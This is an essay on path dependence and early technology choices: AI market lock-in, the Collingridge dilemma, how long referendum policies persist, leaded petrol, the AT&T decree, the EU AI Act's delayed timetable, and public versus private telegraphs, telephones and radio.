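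Petrol cars were a reasonable choice in 1910, since many drivers had nowhere to charge an electric one. By the time most of those drivers had electricity, the filling stations, mechanics and factories were already set up for petrol cars. A country can still leave such a path. In Norway, almost nine in ten new cars were electric by 2024, but the change took more than a century and required generous tax breaks.

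### Increasing returns in AI

AI has several sources of increasing returns, and they do not all protect the same thing. People mention data most often. A company with more users sees more questions and corrections, which can help it train a better model. But competitors can also train their models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation, so they get part of the benefit. In Arthur's model, if each purchase of either technology adds 0.1 to that technology's value and 0.05 to its rival's, A needs a lead of 40 to capture the market, instead of the 20 it would need without the spillover.

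The link between chips and software is more like the keyboard. Most AI researchers learned to program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that the company introduced in 2007 and that works only with its own hardware. Every new tool written for CUDA gives the next programmer another reason to use it. Very large companies can afford to switch to other chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them. A university laboratory with two programmers and a lot of old CUDA code has much less choice.

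Developers also get used to a particular model. They write instructions that suit it, test their products against it and learn where it tends to fail. Common standards make it easier to switch models. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software and data, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. The protocol becomes more useful as more developers support it, but they can use it with either company's models. As with QWERTY, a standard may last without keeping customers loyal to the firm that introduced it.

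Capital can produce increasing returns through expectations. Investors who think a company will win give it money for computing power, which improves its models and makes the prediction more likely to come true. The early losses that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are easy to finance in such a market. This helps a challenger overcome a leader's head start, but only if investors expect it to succeed, and it does little for a university or a small firm.

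### Switching between AI models

OpenAI, the early leader, lost share among businesses, when its share should have kept growing if increasing returns had already locked customers in. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, based on a survey of 150 technical decision-makers, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo has a financial interest in that result because it is an investor in Anthropic, and the sample was small, but the change is too large to fit a market that had tipped to OpenAI in 2023.

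The same survey found that only 11% of customers had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already used and 23% had changed nothing. The two findings are compatible because the market was growing fast and many businesses buy from more than one AI company. A supplier can lose its lead when new customers and new projects go elsewhere, even if its existing customers stay. But once most businesses have built their main systems, there will be fewer new projects to win, and the reluctance to switch will matter more.

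Usage records also show a mixture of switching and staying. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Its study *State of AI* (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Most groups of new users soon drifted away from a model, but about 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. The study suggests that people stay with the first model that solves a problem they could not solve before. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so ordinary businesses probably switch less.

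The public can move quickly too. At the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Defense Department after the department fell out with Anthropic, the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Downloads are weak evidence of switching, since people can install a second app and keep the first. Within days Anthropic was promoting a way for new users to import what another chatbot had remembered about them. Such memories make it harder for existing users to leave, but they don't make a chatbot more attractive to someone who has never used it. They can therefore retain customers without the increasing returns that drive Arthur's model.

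None of these companies has the hold on its market that Western Union had after 1866. But evidence about customers cannot settle whether AI as a whole is on a lasting path, because customers choose among models built in much the same way. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks were an old idea that became practical on a large scale only when researchers ran them on chips made for video games. Chip designers now build for neural networks, which makes any very different approach slower and more expensive to try. Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may therefore never reveal a better approach, if one exists.

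Nobody knows whether a better alternative to the present path exists, so by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard the path is not an avoidable error. Arthur suggested in 1983 that a central authority could pay people to explore promising but less popular technologies. For AI, that might mean public grants for unusual chips and for methods that run badly on Nvidia's chips. Officials would be no better than investors at picking the winner, and the navy's reactor is a reason not to let a single agency's needs decide. Grants to several small projects would at least produce some experience with technologies that buyers did not choose.

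## Whether early laws and rules last

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that there is no good time for a government to redirect a technology. While the technology is new, officials can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have organised their work and their towns around it, and change has become expensive and slow. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

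Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, largely equates the Collingridge dilemma with the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. But even a legislature that could pass laws overnight would still face the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only once people have deployed it widely and built it into social and economic life. A law passed quickly may therefore address the wrong harm.

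Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a town council unsure about closing a street to cars can put out plastic barriers for a summer before it digs up the road. This advice creates a problem for people who want early rules to bind powerful companies, because if the public can easily correct a rule, a company's lobbyists can easily weaken it too.

Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) why political choices may be even harder to reverse than purchases. A buyer in Arthur's model could choose the less popular technology, but a law applies to everyone, so nobody can try the alternative alone. The winners of an early political contest can also use public authority to change later ones in their favour. Other people make plans that depend on the law. In many state pension systems, for example,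 today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Switching to individual savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents and for itself. Pierson added that politics has weaker ways of correcting mistakes than markets do. Voters struggle to trace results to a particular policy, and politicians facing an election have little reason to accept losses now for benefits decades later.

### Close referendums since 1900

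Pierson gives reasons to expect laws to last but doesn't estimate how long. Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, measured persistence using more than 800 state policies that American voters have narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the study's abstract.

Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so simply comparing laws that passed with proposals that failed would be misleading. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. He collected referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50%. A proposal that wins 50.4% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.6%, and rain on polling day could have reversed either result. If the first is law decades later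 and the second is not, the vote itself is probably the reason.

The day after a referendum, the share of policies in force is close to 100 percentage points higher among those that barely passed than among those that barely failed. The gap narrows over the following years and decades as some of the rejected proposals pass at a second or third attempt, then almost stops narrowing. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that a policy is in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

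Rejected proposals seldom return after the first decades because people stop thinking about them. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and perhaps no one cares enough to gather signatures and pay for another campaign. The same lack of interest helps keep policies that passed in place. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built up their own support over time.

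That last finding is a problem for Pierson's account, which depends partly on laws creating groups that defend them. Each explanation could be right about different laws. A small and determined campaign can remove a bad law that survives through neglect, but if the law survives because an industry profits from it, the campaign will have to defeat the industry.

### The arithmetic of repeal

Even if legislators repeal only 2% of the remaining laws each year, most will be gone within a century. The share still in force after t years is 0.98^t, which is about 49% after 35 years and 13% after 100.

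The effect of a vote also depends on how often rejected proposals come back. Suppose that each year a law in force has a chance r of repeal, and a rejected proposal has a chance a of adoption. The gap between the two groups then shrinks by the fraction r + a every year, so after t years it is:

(1 − r − a)^t

Suppose that each year a law in force has a 2% chance of being repealed, and a law not in force has a 1% chance of being adopted. After 35 years, a law that passed the original vote is about 34 percentage points more likely to be in force than one that failed. If a law would soon have passed anyway, it can last a long time even though the original vote made little difference.

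These formulas assume that all laws face the same risk. Freitas-Groff's results do not fit that assumption, because the gap narrowed quickly at first and then hardly at all. The risk probably differs a good deal between laws. The table compares two groups of laws. In the first, each of 100 laws has a 2% chance of repeal each year. In the second, half the laws have a 4% chance and nobody ever challenges the rest.

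| Years after passage | Still standing, equal risk | Still standing, mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 83 |
| 35 | 49 | 62 |
| 100 | 13 | 51 |

The groups start with the same average risk of repeal and are hard to tell apart for the first ten years. By the end of the century, nearly every law left in the mixed group is one that nobody wanted to repeal. The fact that a law is very old is therefore weak evidence that opponents tried to repeal it and failed.

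### From referendums to technology law

Most technology law comes from legislatures and agencies, not referendums. Freitas-Groff's smaller samples of state and congressional legislation showed a pattern similar to the referendums, with one important exception. When Congress rejects a bill, it often passes a weaker version later, and the same is roughly true of taxes. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a single text, whereas legislators can bargain over a number or a date. Much of technology law consists of numbers and dates, such as the computing thresholds in export controls, so it may change more than the referendum results suggest.

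Policies also persisted less when they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the campaign. AI receives heavy news coverage, which suggests that its most prominent rules will not last as long as an obscure state law. Rejected ideas may also come back more often. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local votes on preserving land and found that places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums. Like land conservation, AI regulation has organised supporters who can return with a cheaper proposal.

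The parts of technology law that few people notice at first may be the most likely to last. When Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996, people argued publicly about its ban on sending indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that ban the following year. A less prominent part of the same law, Section 230, protected websites from liability for what their users posted, and it shaped the internet industry for decades. Section 230 lasted at first because few people paid attention to it. By the time it became controversial, its critics disagreed about what should replace it, and large companies depended on it, which gave them the kind of interest in keeping it that Pierson describes.

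### Leaded petrol

The historian Douglas Sackman, writing for the American Historical Association (2026), worries that the rush to put generative AI into education will one day look like the decision to put lead in petrol. Carmakers of the 1920s wanted to stop engine knock, a fault in how fuel burns that limited engine power. Sackman points out that ethanol, an alcohol, also prevented knock and was a safe alternative. But nobody could patent ethanol as a fuel additive, while a company could patent the use of tetraethyl lead. Private firms therefore profited from an additive that harmed the people who breathed the exhaust.

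The patent was probably not the only reason for choosing lead over ethanol. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, discovered the effect of tetraethyl lead in 1921, and less than a teaspoon treated a gallon of petrol. Ethanol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, so using it would have required a large new supply and displaced some of the petrol oil companies wanted to sell. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to market the lead additive.

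That October, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some of them in violent delirium, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington. *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, recounts that a representative of Ethyl called the additive a "gift of God" and argued that the country could not give it up on the basis of fears. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed.

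The conference left the question to a committee of experts, who had about seven months. They examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep studying the subject. The government did not fund that work, and Ethyl went back to selling the additive.

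For the next four decades, the leading American authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured the age of the Earth from traces of lead, challenged the first claim. He estimated that Americans typically carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

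Commercial interests changed too. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and manufacturers met the limits by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel for its cars. Federal regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol during the 1970s, cut it to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

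The Collingridge dilemma doesn't fit leaded gasoline well. By 1925 doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, the fuel had been on sale for only two years, and its maker had already taken it off the market. Officials had a warning and could easily have acted on it. But they let sales resume unless critics could prove harm from low doses, and left the industry to look for that proof. Collingridge treats ignorance as a fact about new technologies, but some of the ignorance in this case resulted from who paid for research.

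For AI, the lesson about research is stronger than Sackman's comparison of harms. He fears that students who hand their writing to a machine will lose the ability to think critically, and he describes a student who used AI without permission for part of an early draft, then completed the project properly. But a child living beside a busy road in 1970 could not avoid the exhaust the way a student can avoid a chatbot. The case for independent research holds even if the harms differ, because regulators may wait a long time for proof of any harm if AI companies supply most of the evidence about their own products.

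### The AT&T decree of 1956

The Justice Department's case against AT&T shows that governments can sometimes loosen early private control decades later. In 1956 AT&T's Bell System owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. It bought its equipment from its subsidiary Western Electric, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms.

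*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how those plans collapsed. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs and lobbied against breaking up the company. The attorney general asked AT&T to propose concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and the January 1956 settlement closely followed AT&T's suggestions. The company stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States.

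Watzinger and colleagues estimated the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite the patent even when the licence is free, so citations are a rough measure of later invention. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. In 1955, when firms could already expect free licences, the Bell patents began to be cited more than the others. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

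Over five years, the decree increased invention based on Bell's patents by 17%. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, established companies. But there was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a rival with free access to Bell's technology had almost nobody to sell to. In the final version of the study, which has the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirm that the lasting gains came only from other industries.

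Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, gave the lawsuit against AT&T much of the credit for starting the commercial semiconductor industry. The decree that settled it deserves only part of that credit. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor spread dramatically after AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952 and held symposia to teach other firms about the technology. AT&T was already facing the lawsuit by then, so the pending case may have achieved some of what people credit to the settlement.

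A House subcommittee reported in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained Bell's supplier. That was fair as far as telephones were concerned, but the subcommittee could not yet see how much the free patents would help other industries. Change in telephone equipment required stronger measures. After the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19%, and companies outside Bell accounted for the growth.

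A similar order for AI could require companies to license their models or patents to anyone. The Bell evidence suggests that licensing would help small firms in fields the AI companies have not entered. Licensing would help direct competitors much less if those companies also controlled the cloud services or apps through which customers buy AI.

### Reversals that people forget

Most arguments about early choices rely on famous examples, and choices with lasting effects are more likely to become famous. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Suppose a country makes 100 early choices about technologies and later reverses 80 of them. If historians write about 90% of the lasting choices but only 10% of the reversed ones, readers will learn of 18 that lasted and 8 that did not. They will conclude that about 70% of early choices last,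 when the true figure is 20%.

British law once required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag. Parliament dropped the requirement for light vehicles in 1896, and people now remember it mostly as a joke. The US government's monopoly on civilian nuclear power lasted eight years and is much less famous than the Manhattan Project. A list of only the early rules that still govern an industry, such as the licensing of radio stations, would omit both.

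The bias can also work the other way, because many lasting rules are too dull for anyone to write about, and the referendum results suggest that neglected policies last especially well. Freitas-Groff avoided both problems by starting from the votes and including proposals that lost, so a policy entered his data whether or not anyone remembered it.

Other studies claim that effects last much longer, for centuries. They typically compare many places and find that a historical factor, such as the slave trade or a colonial boundary, predicts incomes or attitudes there today. Economists call such findings historical persistence. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that the usual statistical tests make these connections look far more certain than they are.

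Neighbouring places resemble each other, which can produce misleading correlations. If rich towns cluster in the north of a country, and towns with old monasteries happen to cluster there too, monasteries will seem to predict wealth even if they had no effect on it. Also, 250 towns don't provide 250 independent pieces of evidence, because nearby towns are alike. Conley and Kelly demonstrated this by generating two unrelated sets of random values for 250 imaginary towns, with realistic clustering. A sound test should find a connection between the two sets about 5% of the time, but a standard test found one in 38% of trials.

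Morgan Kelly and Timothy Conley then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for geography. Only two remained statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. They stress that they have not disproved any particular study. History may matter as much as its proponents believe, but the data cannot show that it does.

The referendum study relies on the luck of close votes, not on differences between regions, so this criticism does not directly apply to it. But people often cite effects that have lasted centuries as proof that today's decisions about AI will shape the distant future, and the criticism does count against that argument. The better evidence covers decades, and even over that span the effect of a choice depends on what people decided and who kept paying attention.

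### The EU AI Act's new timetable

Governments have already rewritten some of the first rules for AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. An executive order is easy to reverse because the next president can do it alone. The European Union's AI Act is harder to change because both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree.

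The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and permits "high-risk" ones, such as screening job or loan applicants, if companies meet duties that include risk management and human oversight. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. Negotiators had expected to agree in April to postpone them, but a dispute over AI built into products such as machinery delayed the agreement, according to Mondaq. The law postponing them, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act.

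In December 2026 the timetable stands as follows:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged, in force |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged, in force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
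| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the eight categories of stand-alone systems have not changed. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the new ban as the ninth prohibited practice. Legislators therefore gave companies more time to comply but also made the law stricter by adding a ban.

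Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment should have changed more, because it is mostly cosmetic and only delays the requirements. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, reports an estimate that complying will cost €29,300 per system per year. At that rate, the 16-month delay saves a company about €39,000 for each stand-alone system, but the company will still have to pay the yearly cost afterwards.

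The amendment fits the pattern in Congress, where legislators bargain over the details of a policy more readily than they abandon it. It postponed the deadlines before most high-risk systems had to comply, but kept the Act's division of AI into levels of risk. The delay probably lets more systems escape the rules, because the original Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A hiring tool that an employer buys in 2027 could stay exempt for as long as its design stays much the same.

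## Whether public or private ownership changed the outcome

By the 1860s private companies ran the telegraph in both Britain and the United States. In February 1870 the British Post Office took over the inland lines, while Western Union remained privately owned. The British record is therefore the best available evidence of what a public telegraph might have done in the United States.

It is safer to compare how far Britain and the United States each moved from their own starting points than to compare them directly after 1870, because they already differed in ways that affect telegrams. In 1878, according to a newspaper item in the Papers Past archive, Western Union had 211,055 miles of wire and Britain had 113,734, but the American wire served an area about 25 times as large. Distance made telegrams more expensive to send in the United States, but also more useful than in Britain, where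 a letter posted in London reached most towns the next day. Britain was richer per person in 1870, though Americans were catching up, and it already had post offices near most homes, where adding a telegraph counter was cheap.

The two countries also influenced each other. *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement in Great Britain and the United States* (Hochfelder, 2000) found that British nationalisation helped unite American reformers. They never won a public telegraph, but they pressed Western Union into improving its service. Some of Western Union's good performance may therefore have depended on Britain's public telegraph, and a comparison between the two countries would miss this.

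### Telegrams before and after 1870

British telegraph companies carried just under 65,000 public messages in 1850 and about a hundred times as many by 1868, when Parliament voted to buy them out. They alternated between competing on price and agreeing not to. The United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Company, which opened in July 1860, planned to copy the penny post by charging one shilling for twenty words over any distance, according to BT Archives. By 1865 it had joined its rivals in an agreement to charge more for longer distances. Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, demanded lower rates, and most newspapers resented the companies' control of telegraphed news.

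The Post Office brought back the uniform one-shilling rate in 1870 and cut the minimum charge to sixpence in 1885. The table compares its record with the American one. The later British totals come from Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907), the American totals from NBER's *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States*, and the American prices from Nonnenmacher.

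| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Price, 1870 | 24 cents for 20 words, any distance | $1.00 for 10 words, New York to Chicago |
| Price, 1890 | 12 cents for 12 words, any distance | $0.40 for 10 words, New York to Chicago |
| Messages, 1868 | About 6.5 million (0.2 per person) | 6.4 million (0.2 per person) |
| Messages, 1895 | 79.4 million (2.0 per person) | 58.3 million (0.8 per person) |
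| Messages, 1902 | 92.5 million (2.2 per person) | 69.4 million (0.9 per person) |

(American message totals cover Western Union only. British totals for 1895 and 1902 are for the twelve months from April.)

In 1868, before Britain nationalised its telegraphs, Britons and Americans used the telegraph about equally. By 1902, Americans sent about 1.1 telegrams each, half the British figure, even assuming that Western Union had only 80% of the American market. Permanent differences such as distance can't easily explain a gap that barely existed in 1868. The telephone explains some of it, because many more Americans had one and could call across town instead of sending a telegram. The later British totals may also include press and foreign messages that the 1868 figure leaves out. But the Post Office's low prices probably contributed to a gap this large.

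The Post Office also put a telegraph in every office that issued money orders, whether or not the business there would cover its cost, according to History of Information's *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized*. President Grant wanted an American postal telegraph for a similar reason. He told Congress in 1871 that it would reach parts of the country where private companies would not build, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013).

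### Who paid for cheap telegrams

Western Union's large profits explain only part of the difference in price. Its average charge in 1900 was 30 cents, and would have been about 20 cents with no profit. Longer lines probably explain part of the rest, and British taxpayers covered another part.

The British government first expected to pay $15 million to $20 million for the telegraphs but paid about $40 million. The railways' rights over the lines beside their tracks, which officials valued at $3.5 million, cost more than $10 million. Meyer, an American economist who opposed state ownership, blames Disraeli's ministry, which he says wanted to show progress before the 1868 election and gave the telegraph companies, the railways and the newspapers almost everything they asked for.

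Private owners' claims therefore made the change expensive, as the congressional committee of 1842 had predicted for the United States, but did not prevent it. In 1866 Congress gave the government the right to buy every American telegraph line at a price set by five independent arbitrators, but the government never used that right.

Running the British telegraph also cost more than its planners expected. Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official who made the case for nationalisation, predicted that operating costs would take 51% to 56% of revenue. They averaged more than 92.5%, which left too little to pay the interest on the purchase. Meyer calls this a financial failure, and by his figures the annual deficits totalled 26.5% of the capital invested. Over about 35 years, that is less than 1% of the capital a year, which seems a modest price for doubling the use of the telegraph.

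The losses were also partly a choice. The telegraph was covering its interest by about 1880. The House of Commons, led by a member from Glasgow, then nearly halved the charges against the ministry's wishes, and later wage increases used up the next surplus. By 1902–03 wages and salaries alone came to 13 cents per telegram, more than the minimum charge. British customers and staff received money that an American company would have paid to its shareholders.

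Newspapers gained too. Scudamore gave them a rate he thought unprofitable, and Meyer complains that the state ended up subsidising betting on horse races. The low rate was open to any newspaper, even though it looks like a reward for the press's campaign for nationalisation. A new British paper could therefore afford telegraphed news without its rivals' consent, unlike an American paper outside the Associated Press.

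### The telephone under state and private owners

The Post Office did much worse with the telephone. In 1880, as Broadband Breakfast notes, a British court ruled that a telephone counted as a telegraph under existing law. The ruling extended the Post Office's monopoly to an invention that threatened its telegraph business. The Post Office licensed private telephone companies, took a tenth of their receipts and bought out the largest of them at the end of 1911. Shortly before the First World War, the United States had almost ten telephones for every hundred people, while Britain had fewer than two. Hochfelder concludes that the postal telegraph held back the telephone in Britain.

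Wallsten's *Ringing in the 20th Century* found a similar pattern in more countries, using data from around the world in 1913 and from Europe between 1892 and 1914. State monopolies had substantially fewer telephones per person than private monopolies and charged more for long-distance calls. Their rural service was also worse, although serving the countryside is a common reason for public ownership. Wallsten controlled for income and, where the data permitted, for fixed differences between countries, such as terrain, and for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Telephone companies also grew more slowly where their licences let the state take over their assets, probably because investors feared losing what they built.

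*Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 2005) found that the main influence on whether a state controlled the telephone was its earlier involvement in the telegraph. This makes it less likely that governments took over the telephone mainly where its prospects were already poor, which would have made public ownership look worse than it was. It also suggests a reason for the poor results under public ownership, since a government that owned a telegraph had revenue to protect from the telephone.

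Private firms also wanted to protect the telegraph. In 1879 Western Union and the Bell company signed a contract that gave Bell the telephone business and left the telegraph to Western Union. Unlike the Post Office, which had the law to keep rivals out, Western Union had only this contract. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) shows that Bell, with better technology and more market power, moved into long-distance communication anyway.

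The American lead in telephones also owed a good deal to competition. According to Janson and Yoo, the number of American telephones grew by about 6% a year while Bell's patents gave it a monopoly. After competitors entered in 1894, the number grew by 20% a year, and the new companies served small towns and farms that Bell had ignored. Bell was privately owned throughout, so a change of ownership cannot explain the faster growth.

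### The American takeover of 1918

The United States tried government control of the telephone for one year. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had argued since 1913 that the government should own the telegraph and the telephone. He got his chance during the First World War, when telegraph operators were threatening to strike, officials were warning about spies, and the government had already taken over the railways and radio. The only witnesses at the House hearing on the takeover were Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known to favor making it permanent.

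Congress limited the measure to the duration of the war. President Wilson promised to use the power only if the telegraph operators went on strike, and the House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4. Wilson signed it on 16 July 1918 and used the power six days later, although the union had called off its strike.

The companies kept their property and most of their managers. The government promised AT&T, Bell's parent company, its usual dividend of $8 a share and took on the risk of any loss. Burleson had expected AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, to be an autocrat but came to regard him as a friend and confidential adviser. Both wanted one national telephone system. Burleson ordered competing companies to plan mergers where the public wanted them, and he approved 34 mergers. When the owners of a transatlantic cable company refused to combine its operations with Western Union's, he removed them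 from the cable company's management.

Janson and Yoo argue that historians have overlooked Burleson's part in restoring AT&T's monopoly. The company's market share had fallen to about half by 1907 but reached 80% by 1934. In 1913 AT&T made a promise to the Justice Department that slowed its purchases of competitors, and those purchases jumped in 1918. But they had begun to rise in 1917, at the suggestion of independent companies that wanted to sell or exchange territory. In 1921 the independents also helped persuade Congress to lift antitrust limits on telephone mergers. Burleson clearly encouraged consolidation, but 34 mergers in one year can explain only part of a change that took more than two decades.

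Customers had expected public control to bring lower prices. Four weeks after the takeover, Burleson introduced installation fees of $5 to $15, which he reduced to $3.50 after the war ended. Long-distance rates rose 20% in January 1919, and local rates rose that spring. The increases totaled about $50 million. Ten states won injunctions against some of them, but the Supreme Court sided with the government. Despite the increases, the Treasury paid about $13 million to cover losses.

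Workers had also hoped for more from government control. Burleson said that government employees should not belong to outside organisations, by which he apparently meant unions, and he rejected any right to strike against the state. In April 1919 telephone workers struck across New England. By June, AT&T, the independent companies, state regulators and the main witness for telegraph workers all wanted the system back in private hands. Congress agreed, and government control ended at midnight on 31 July.

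The year of government control was a poor test of how a public telephone service would have performed in peacetime. The same managers still ran the same network. AT&T's payroll costs had risen by more than half since 1915, copper had doubled in price, and borrowing had become more expensive. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, told Congress that the government lost money because it could not raise rates as fast as its costs rose, and that the company would have sought increases too.

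The takeover isn't a clear case of lock-in either. A proclamation was enough to move control of the whole industry, and returning it was almost as easy. But the government's control was only temporary. Permanent ownership would have required buying the network, and a December 1918 proposal to negotiate the purchase made no progress. The law also favored private owners, because control returned to them at the end of the war unless Congress acted. Burleson needed a coalition to change that default and had alienated nearly everyone who might have joined it.

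The railways suggest that more was involved than one unpopular official. Congress returned them in 1920 even though railway unions liked government control, which had brought higher wages and an eight-hour day, and the owners were in no hurry to end it. Still, one bad year of government control of the telephones helped to rule out public ownership, which had been an option for decades. Proposals for it continued through the 1920s but never again won much support.

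### Radio in Britain and the United States

American commercial radio began with help from the government. During the First World War, the Navy took over more than fifty commercial stations and closed the rest. Rival companies held conflicting patents on the vacuum tube, a part that good radios needed, so the government protected manufacturers from lawsuits and let them use all the patents. After the war, the Navy asked Congress for permanent control of radio but didn't get it. The Navy did not want to return radio to the American Marconi Company, which it believed British interests controlled, so it asked a senior lawyer at General Electric to form the Radio Corporation of America, in which foreigners could own no more than 20% of the stock.

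Britain also started with a private company. In 1922 the Post Office licensed the British Broadcasting Company, which was owned by radio manufacturers. Listeners paid for it through an annual licence fee, and it carried no advertising. On 1 January 1927 it became a public corporation, the BBC, with the same general manager, John Reith. The manufacturers had little reason to resist, because the company's licence capped its dividends and they made their money selling sets. Four years of private ownership had created no claims like those of the telegraph companies and railways in 1868.

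Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, when hundreds of stations were interfering with one another. The act told a new commission to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but did not require broadcasting to be commercial. The historian Robert McChesney argues in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993) that the commission decided in favor of commercial broadcasting in 1928, when it reassigned most frequencies. It gave the best ones mainly to well-equipped commercial stations and left many university stations to share a frequency or broadcast at limited hours. The number of university stations fell by more than half between 1927 and 1930.

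Some of these stations were short of money and might have closed anyway. But in 1934 the Senate considered an alternative, an amendment that would have reserved a quarter of all channels for non-profit broadcasters. It lost by 42 votes to 23, and the Communications Act of that year kept the commercial system in place.

*Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009), by James Curran and colleagues, tested whether such differences affect what people know by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of four countries. Denmark and Finland had strong public broadcasters, Britain had a mix of public and commercial television, and American television was mostly commercial. About 80% of Danes and Finns could identify the Kyoto accords as a treaty on climate change, compared with about 60% of Britons and fewer than 40% of Americans. The knowledge gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people was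 also smaller in the countries with public broadcasting.

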